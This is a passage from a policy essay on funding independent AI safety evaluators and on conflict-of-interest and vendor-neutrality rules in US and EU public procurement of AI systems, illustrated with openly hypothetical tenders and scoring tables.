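The reserve could pay for 11 such disputes in a year. If developers contested all 18 evaluations, the panels would cost $14.4 million, leaving nothing for incidents. Companies might dispute findings just to drain the reserve. The administrator could charge a company for a panel that rejects its complaint, but this might also discourage some honest complaints.

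The example also shows why payment has to be compulsory. A provides 40 percent of the money, and in a voluntary pool it could leave after a bad report. The pool would lose that money, and the public would lose the evaluations of the largest developer. The trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board has a milder form of this weakness. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put in for the first six years, but the board depends on Meta to add more.

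### Objections to the fund

An evaluator that no longer fears losing a developer's contract may come to fear losing the administrator's favor, since a compulsory system would leave it no other buyer for this work. A company or a president who wanted gentler evaluations could influence all of them through that one office. To guard against this, Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms, disclosure and recusal rules for the allocation committee, and suggest that the designation body might be safer outside government. They also want the committee to be "independently selected," but whoever selects it could be influenced too. Withholding the findings from the administrator is a better protection, though it would still learn from the news which evaluators had embarrassed a company.

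The precedents for the plan are also incomplete. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies, is funded by a compulsory levy, but those companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Drug companies' fees pay for reviews by a government agency, not for a market of private evaluators. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer, because it can appoint an outside reviewer and make the firm under review pay, but it does this case by case. These examples show that a law can make an industry pay for oversight, but not that an administrator can assign a whole industry's evaluations well.

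**Cost.** Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should pay because they create the risks, profit from the products and know more about both than anyone else. This is a persuasive reason to charge the industry, but a fee based on workload can burden small companies. If D takes in $500 million a year, its $4.8 million fee is almost 1 percent of its revenue. If A takes in $20 billion, its $24 million fee is 0.12 percent. Adding a sliding scale based on revenue would narrow the gap. Collecting the fees should be easier than setting them, since Illinois already plans to divide the cost of running its law among large developers and could use a similar levy to pay for the audits.

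Qualified evaluators are scarce, and many share friends, former employers and ideas with the staff of AI companies. Conflict-of-interest rules reduce the number available further. Suppose five IVOs can test for biological risks. Two have to step aside because their specialists' families own shares in the developer, one has no free staff, and one is ineligible because it did the last evaluation. The committee has one candidate left, which can charge what it likes. Kalkar and colleagues would let specialists form joint teams, spend part of the fund on training and new IVOs, and designate each IVO only for the work it can do. These measures should help after some years. Until then, the administrator may have to accept some conflicts and disclose them, or postpone evaluations.

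Speed could be as serious a problem as expertise. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that the leading companies average about two months between model releases. If bidding took four weeks and a challenge to the chosen IVO took two more, most of that time would be gone before any testing began. The administrator could avoid this by choosing a few IVOs for each type of risk at the start of the year and assigning one of them as soon as a model was ready.

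## Public purchasing: conflict rules and vendor neutrality

Governments have begun to regulate AI evaluators, but they also depend on evaluators' work when they buy AI systems. A supplier that shaped the test behind a safety record may have an advantage before anyone submits a bid.

A buyer can require a safety record from every bidder, or award points for a good one alongside price and quality. It can also accept the record as proof that a supplier is meeting its contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the US government, now requires contractors to check subcontractors that handle government data in AI systems. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors can document these checks with the subcontractors' own attestations and existing audit or certification materials. A flattering audit can therefore help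 a company win government work long after the audit was done.

A bidder's advantage can be hard to see. Suppose an agency buying a model in early 2025 had awarded points for FrontierMath scores. Every bidder would have taken the same test, but OpenAI owned most of the problems and could read them.

### Three kinds of conflict

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most purchases by US federal agencies, restricts organizational conflicts of interest. In these conflicts, a contractor's other work biases its advice or gives it an unfair advantage in a competition. Lawyers usually distinguish three types, which the Defense Department traced to a 1995 decision involving Aetna Government Health Plans. The definitions below follow the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a rule that the Defense Department, GSA and NASA proposed in January 2025.

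| Type | Definition | How an AI evaluation contractor could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | A bidder has information from the government that other bidders lack and that could help it win | An agency gives it several developers' confidential safety reports to review, and it later bids against them |
| Biased ground rules | While working on one government contract, a company influenced the requirements or scoring for another | It writes an agency's safety test, then offers a product that it knows will pass |
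| Impaired objectivity | A company has a financial or other interest that could keep its advice from being impartial | It scores the safety of a model that its parent company resells |

The proposal's concern about biased ground rules is that a company could skew a later competition in its own favor "whether intentionally or not." This fits the research on auditors who don't notice their own bias.

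### Where the rules stand after the rewrite

Congress ordered an update of the conflict rules in December 2022. According to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*, the law followed public outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time. The update was due by the summer of 2024, but the agencies didn't propose it until January 2025. The proposal would have written the three types of conflict into the FAR and moved the conflict rules from Part 9 to Part 3. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* reports that when the government rewrote Part 3 later that year, it left the proposal for a separate rulemaking.

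That rewrite was part of an overhaul of the whole FAR. In June 2026, OMB (2026), the White House's budget office, announced the first of three sets of proposed rules. The second set, published on September 18, included Part 9. The law firm Wiley notes in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that this set made no substantive change to the conflict rules, despite the long-pending update. In *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), Wiley expected the third set before the end of the year. On November 9, an OMB official still described the overhaul as "in the middle of being completed," according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026).

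The old rules therefore still apply. They remain in both *Subpart 9.5* (2026), the official edition that took effect in March, and *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text that nearly all agencies already use. The subpart sets out two general principles, preventing biased judgment and preventing unfair competitive advantage, followed by more specific rules.

### What an evaluator may sell afterwards

A contractor that helps write a work statement, the description of what the government wants to buy, normally can't supply the system or service itself. *FAR Overhaul* gives an example of a similar rule, in which a company that writes the performance criteria for a computer purchase has to stay out of the first hardware competition that follows. An evaluation company that an agency hires to write its AI safety requirements would presumably have to stay out of the resulting purchase too. The contract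 has to tie the end of the ban to a date or an identifiable event.

One exception to the work-statement rule, which could matter a good deal in AI, lets a contractor supply the system if more than one contractor helped prepare the work statement. If two large developers help an agency write its safety test, the rule bars neither from supplying the system, even if the test suits only those two. Companies may also bid after helping to refine specifications as industry representatives, if government officials supervise the work. This would probably cover developers who work on a testing standard through a trade body.

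The rules are harder to apply to influence that a supplier gains outside government contracts. In the 2025 proposal, biased ground rules come from work on a government contract, and unequal access concerns information that the government provided. OpenAI got its access to FrontierMath through a private agreement with Epoch AI, so its advantage in the imagined purchase would meet neither definition, though the harm to other bidders would be much the same. A contracting officer, the official who awards the contract, could still act, because the current rules recognize that conflicts can arise in situations they don't list. Using a different test or commissioning new questions would be simpler.

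The rules on confidential information suit AI evaluation better. A contractor that sees other companies' proprietary information while advising the government must sign agreements with them to protect it and use it only for that work, and the contracting officer must obtain copies. An evaluator that learned how a rival's safeguards work could still find the knowledge hard to ignore when designing its own product, so a temporary ban on bidding may be safer.

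An agency can hire a contractor to evaluate the contractor's own offers or a competitor's if it considers the safeguards adequate, because the rule prohibits such evaluations only "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity." The agency's head or a senior delegate can also waive any of the conflict rules, but only in writing.

The 2025 proposal, if adopted, would still leave a gap because it exempts purchases of commercial products. It might cover a contract to test a chatbot but not the purchase of the chatbot itself.

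### What the White House memoranda ask for

Two OMB memoranda from 2025 deal specifically with AI. In the first, M-25-22, OMB told agencies to encourage competition and avoid lock-in, which occurs when changing suppliers becomes too expensive or difficult. Agencies were to seek contract terms on transparent pricing, knowledge transfer, and the ability to move data and models elsewhere. OMB also told them to test proposed systems before choosing one, where practicable, and to keep monitoring the system they bought.

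The second, M-26-04, covers large language models and carries out a presidential order against what the administration calls "woke AI." Contracts must require models to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must also obtain basic documents from the supplier, including an acceptable use policy and a model card, system card or similar description.

The ideological neutrality requirement in M-26-04 concerns a model's answers, not fairness between suppliers. A model could meet it in a tender that only one company could enter. The memo also makes the developer's account of its testing part of the buyer's evidence, and developers perform most of the evaluations in such accounts themselves.

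GSA has since added some related requirements to its contracts through a clause that took effect on October 19, 2026, for new purchases of language model systems that handle government data. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that works through intermediate steps must provide an audit trail and a summary of the steps it records. This gives the agency some evidence from its own use of the system, but much less than METR saw at OpenAI, because the summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

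Legal 500 reports that the clause also covers data portability, exit planning and notice of changes to the model. Advance notice would help an agency judge whether its safety evidence is still current, because an evaluation of one version may reveal little about the next. A contractor that builds its service on another company's model remains responsible even though it doesn't control that model, so it needs the developer to tell it about changes.

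The government isn't entirely neutral between suppliers, since the GSA clause requires contractors to use American systems as much as they can. Suppliers also influenced the clause. GSA narrowed its March 2026 draft after industry criticism and made further changes between June and September, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). Outsiders can see what changed because the drafts were published, but a supplier that privately suggests a test to an agency leaves much less evidence.

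### Models for a dollar

In August 2025, GSA opened USAi, a platform on which federal employees could try models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That month, GSA also announced purchasing deals at nominal prices. OpenAI and Anthropic offered a year's access to their assistants for $1, while Google charged 47 cents per agency.

Such prices can't cover the cost of the service, so the suppliers presumably hope for later sales. In a hypothetical example, an agency's 10,000 employees use an assistant for $1 in the first year, and the supplier then charges $20 per person a month, or $2.4 million a year. A rival charging $15 would save the agency $600,000 a year. If retraining staff and rebuilding connections to other software cost $1 million, the agency would take 20 months to recover that cost. It might reasonably stay with the first supplier even if the rival had a better safety record.

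The federal conflict rules offer little protection here, because the 2025 proposal treats experience from earlier government work as a "natural advantage" that is not enough to create a conflict. According to National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026), another proposed FAR change would require agencies to use certain designated governmentwide contracts whenever a suitable one exists. This could make a supplier's early lead more important, since if a dollar deal led to one of those designations, competitors outside that contract would find it much harder to sell to agencies.

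GSA runs USAi, so agencies can compare models on their own work without relying on a supplier's demonstration. It is less clear who decides which safety tests a model must pass before it is added, who runs those tests and whether rejected suppliers can see the results. Employees can't answer these questions by trying the models. Someone who summarizes memos with a model for a month will learn whether it writes well, but probably not whether an attacker could make it disclose personal records. GSA could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing, for each model, the version tested, who tested it and the pass mark.

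### The European approach

The European Union's main procurement directive, from 2014, is more lenient than the American rules toward a bidder that helped prepare a tender. Under Article 41, the buyer must keep that help from distorting competition. It should share the relevant information with the other bidders and give them enough time to prepare. It can exclude the company only if nothing else would ensure equal treatment, and it must first let the company show that its involvement doesn't distort competition. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in *Fabricom* (2005) that Belgium couldn't automatically exclude everyone who had done preparatory work.

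This approach keeps scarce experts available, but it corrects unequal access to information better than it corrects biased requirements. Suppose an AI developer persuades a ministry to measure safety in a way that suits its own model. Sending competitors every email from those discussions would help them understand the requirement, but not meet it.

Under Article 42, a technical specification normally may not name a particular make, source or process if this would favor or eliminate certain companies or products. The buyer may name one when it can't otherwise describe what it needs precisely enough, but must then add the words "or equivalent." In *DYKA Plastics* (2025), a Belgian network operator specified clay or concrete sewer pipes, which shut out a maker of plastic pipes. The court held that a buyer must allow equivalents when it prescribes a material, unless the subject of the contract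 makes that material inevitable. American agencies have long used a similar formula, "brand name or equal," and list the characteristics an equal product must have.

Under the directive, a buyer that asks for a certificate from a particular testing body must also accept one from an equivalent body. If a bidder could not obtain the certificate in time, through no fault of its own, the buyer must consider other suitable proof, such as the manufacturer's technical file. The bidder still has to prove that its product meets the requirement. These rules were written for accredited bodies, and many AI evaluators have no accreditation, so buyers and bidders could easily disagree about which evaluators are equivalent.

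### One tender written two ways

In this invented tender, a public benefits office wants an AI assistant that won't reveal one applicant's records to another. It could use either of these clauses:

- **Named certificate:** The bidder must hold a safety certificate from Harbor Labs.
- **Stated property:** The bidder must show that the version it offers refuses at least 95 percent of attempts to obtain another person's records, over at least 1,000 attempts. The bidder may not own the evaluator or pay it according to the result. The office will accept any report that meets these conditions, and will arrange a test for a bidder without one.

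The tender is open for eight weeks, but Harbor Labs has a 14-week waiting list. Harbor also belongs to Alder, one of the suppliers. Similarly, OpenAI agreed to buy the testing company Promptfoo.

| Supplier | Price | Evidence it already has | Named certificate | Stated property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $3.0 million | Certificate from its own subsidiary, Harbor | Can bid | Can bid if it passes the office's test |
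| Birch | $2.6 million | University report showing 970 refusals in 1,000 attempts | Cannot bid | Can bid |
| Cedar | $2.2 million | None from outside the company | Cannot bid | Can bid if it passes the office's test |
| Dogwood | $3.1 million | Harbor certificate for last year's version | Can bid | Can bid if the new version passes |
| Elm | $2.4 million | University report showing 880 refusals in 1,000 attempts | Cannot bid | Cannot bid |

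Requiring the named certificate leaves only Alder and Dogwood in the competition. Because Alder controls the certifier, it could also influence how soon its competitors get certificates for the next tender. The clause doesn't guarantee safety, because Dogwood can rely on a test of a model it no longer offers.

Under the second clause, Birch can bid at once, and the office arranges tests for Alder, Cedar and Dogwood at $60,000 each. Suppose Cedar fails and the other two pass. Birch then has the lowest remaining price, $400,000 below Alder's. If Birch wins, the office saves $220,000 after paying $180,000 for the tests. The neutral clause would have cost the office money if Birch's price had been less than $180,000 below Alder's.

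The number of attempts matters because "equivalent" evidence can be much weaker than it looks. Birch's 97 percent has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, so it clears the threshold. With 100 attempts, the same percentage would have a margin of more than 3 points, and the true rate could easily be below 95 percent. The attacks also need to be comparable, since almost any model will refuse crude requests. The office could publish the types of attack it cares about but keep the exact wording secret until the test.

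In the EU, the office would probably break the law by insisting on Harbor's certificate. In the US, a supplier could challenge the requirement as more restrictive than the government's needs justify.

### A consultant that sells one model and scores them all

Suppose the office uses the second clause and pays a consultant $80,000 to score the bids. The consultant also resells Alder's model and would earn a 10 percent commission, or $300,000, if Alder won. Each bid can earn up to 40 points for price, 40 for service quality and 20 for the strength of its safety evidence. The bid with the lowest price gets all 40 price points, and each other bid gets 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price.

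| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Service quality | 33.0 | 31.0 |
| Safety evidence, from an impartial scorer | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| **Total with the impartial scorer** | **81.7** | **86.0** |
| Safety evidence, from the consultant | 17.0 | 12.0 |
| **Total with the consultant** | **84.7** | **83.0** |

Dogwood is well behind in both cases. The consultant changes the winner by moving each safety score three points, and could defend both changes. It might write, and believe, that the university has less experience than other evaluators or that Alder's documentation is clearer.

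The FAR rule on scoring doesn't fit the case perfectly, because the consultant isn't bidding and could argue that it is scoring neither its own offer nor a competitor's. But the broader principle against roles that might bias a contractor's judgment clearly applies. Accenture would have a similar problem if an agency hired it to score a bid based on Claude, since it both evaluates Anthropic's models and helps sell them.

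The consultant could have the other two conflicts as well. If it had also drafted the safety requirement, it would have helped set the ground rules for a sale it profits from. If it read Birch's confidential test report and later helped Alder prepare another bid, Alder would benefit from information that Birch's other competitors never saw.

### When neutrality excludes the experts

Strict neutrality rules can leave a buyer without anyone who understands the tests. Many people who know how to get around a model's safeguards work for AI developers, for evaluators that depend on developers' access, or for companies that sell AI services. An office that rejects everyone with such a tie may end up hiring a general technology consultant who has never tried to get around a model's safeguards.

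Such a consultant might make the mistake in the example's second clause, which measures only refusals. An assistant that refused every request would score 100 percent but be useless. An expert would also require the assistant to answer nearly all legitimate questions, such as applicants' questions about their own records. The expert would probably also know which attacks work and which every modern model already resists.

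The current US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) lets companies that developed a product compete to produce it, on the grounds that they know it best and can often start sooner. A 2025 proposal to amend it would require contracting officers to base a finding of conflict on hard facts, not suspicion, and to explore alternatives before disqualifying a bidder over unequal access to information. It would also let officers accept some risk of biased advice if the expected benefit outweighed the risk and the risk was manageable.

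An expert with a conflict of interest can therefore be worth hiring, but the safeguard has to suit the conflict. The proposal would require bidders to disclose relevant relationships before the award and contractors to report new ones afterwards. Disclosure lets the buyer choose a remedy, but it would not weaken the consultant's $300,000 incentive.

Separating teams does more to protect confidential information than to prevent biased scoring. If the people who read Birch's report can't share files with the people who sell Alder's model, Alder's next bid is less likely to benefit from the report. But both teams still work for a company that profits if Alder wins, so scoring could still be biased. The Federal Register proposal recommends such barriers mainly for conflicts involving confidential information. It would make any agreed safeguards of this kind part of the contract, so breaking them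 would breach the contract.

A second scorer helps only if the buyer combines the scores carefully. In the example, averaging the consultant's safety scores with the impartial scorer's gives Alder 83.2 points and Birch 84.5, so Birch wins again. But a consultant who expects averaging can exaggerate. If the consultant had given Alder 19 for safety and Birch 10, Alder would have won 84.2 to 83.5. The office could instead send any difference of more than two points between the scorers to a third person with no ties to the bidders.

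Recusal from scoring would be a better remedy for this consultant. It could still explain known attacks to the office's staff and comment on a draft of the test, as long as the office also consulted experts with other commercial ties and published their advice to all bidders. People with no stake in the outcome would then write the final requirement and score the bids. Scoring would require less specialist knowledge if the pass mark, the number of attempts and the required types of attack were already fixed.
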